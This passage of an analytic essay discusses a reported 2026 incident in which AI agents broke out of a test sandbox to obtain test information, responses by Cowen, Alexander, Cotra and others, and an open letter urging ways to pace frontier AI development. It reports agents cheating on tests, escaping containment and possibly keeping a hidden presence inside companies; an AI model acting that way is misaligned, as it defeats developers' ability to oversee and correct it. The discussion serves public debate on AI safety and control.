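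By Alexander's account, the economist Tyler Cowen thought the limited damage was a reason to worry less. Alexander replied by comparing the incident to the first cloud at the edge of a hurricane. If the cloud brings only light rain, people learn that the hurricane is real, but they would be foolish to conclude that it is mild. The comparison is fair up to a point, but it assumes that later incidents will be worse, which Cowen would presumably want to see shown. A better argument for Alexander's view is that the agents did little damage at Hugging Face mainly because they were after information about a test. Agents with other aims could have done much more with the same access. A run of incidents in which the agents grew more capable and the harm stayed small would support Cowen, but by autumn 2026 there had been too few to tell.

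### From containing AI to pacing it

Cotra called it a "losing battle" to concentrate only on securing test environments. Developers can strengthen a sandbox, but in six months the agents will be much more capable, and if they have the same motives they will look for the remaining holes. Suppose engineers need nine months to secure a sandbox against each generation of agents. If a new generation arrives every six months, they never catch up. If one arrives every twelve months, the sandbox is secure for three of them. Developers can improve the situation by securing sandboxes faster through better engineering or by slowing the development of new agents.

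She thought future agents might try to keep a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company, and would probably be able to within six months. Compared with the cheating known from early 2026, the July breach felt to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover. That is an impression nobody can measure, but her recommendation doesn't depend on it. She wanted companies, researchers and governments to agree on minimum standards and enforce them on everyone equally, including standards for training models that are not motivated to cheat.

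A week after OpenAI's admission, more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta signed it, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed after it was public. Altman had not signed when Alexander wrote about the letter, but said in an interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt.

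The letter's timing is only weak evidence that it was a response to the breach. Alexander credits several organisations, including MIRI, that had been working towards something similar, and a letter with 1,000 signatures takes time to arrange. The breach probably made the letter easier to sign. It also gave people who had relied on containment a reason to reconsider, because the company that lost control of its agents was one of the best equipped in the world.

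The letter asks for the means to slow down, but not for a slowdown. Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI publication *Transformer*, explained the reasoning in a passage Alexander quotes. No company wants to hold back alone, an obstacle that experts at Schuett's workshop had named in 2023. If each company knows the others would stop too, a government can hold them all to it. The problem is harder between the United States and China, since either could cheat on an agreement. Hashim therefore expected the signatories to want work on treaties, talks with China, and technology for checking that nobody is secretly training a larger model than the rules allow.

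Alexander also thought it would be futile for one company to stop alone. He guessed that removing any one company would slow progress by less than 10%, and that even this was optimistic, because its staff and computers would probably go to its competitors. He preferred that companies say publicly that they would slow down if the others did. According to Alexander, Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was too little, too late.

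Pacing and containment can support each other, whereas containment and alignment were sometimes rivals. OpenAI tightened its sandboxes and extended its monitoring in the same weeks that many of its employees were asking for a way to slow down. Slower development would give engineers more time for that work, and their failures at it are among the best arguments for slowing down. The letter doesn't specify how fast development should go, or what a company would have to show about its sandboxes or its models before moving on to the next model.
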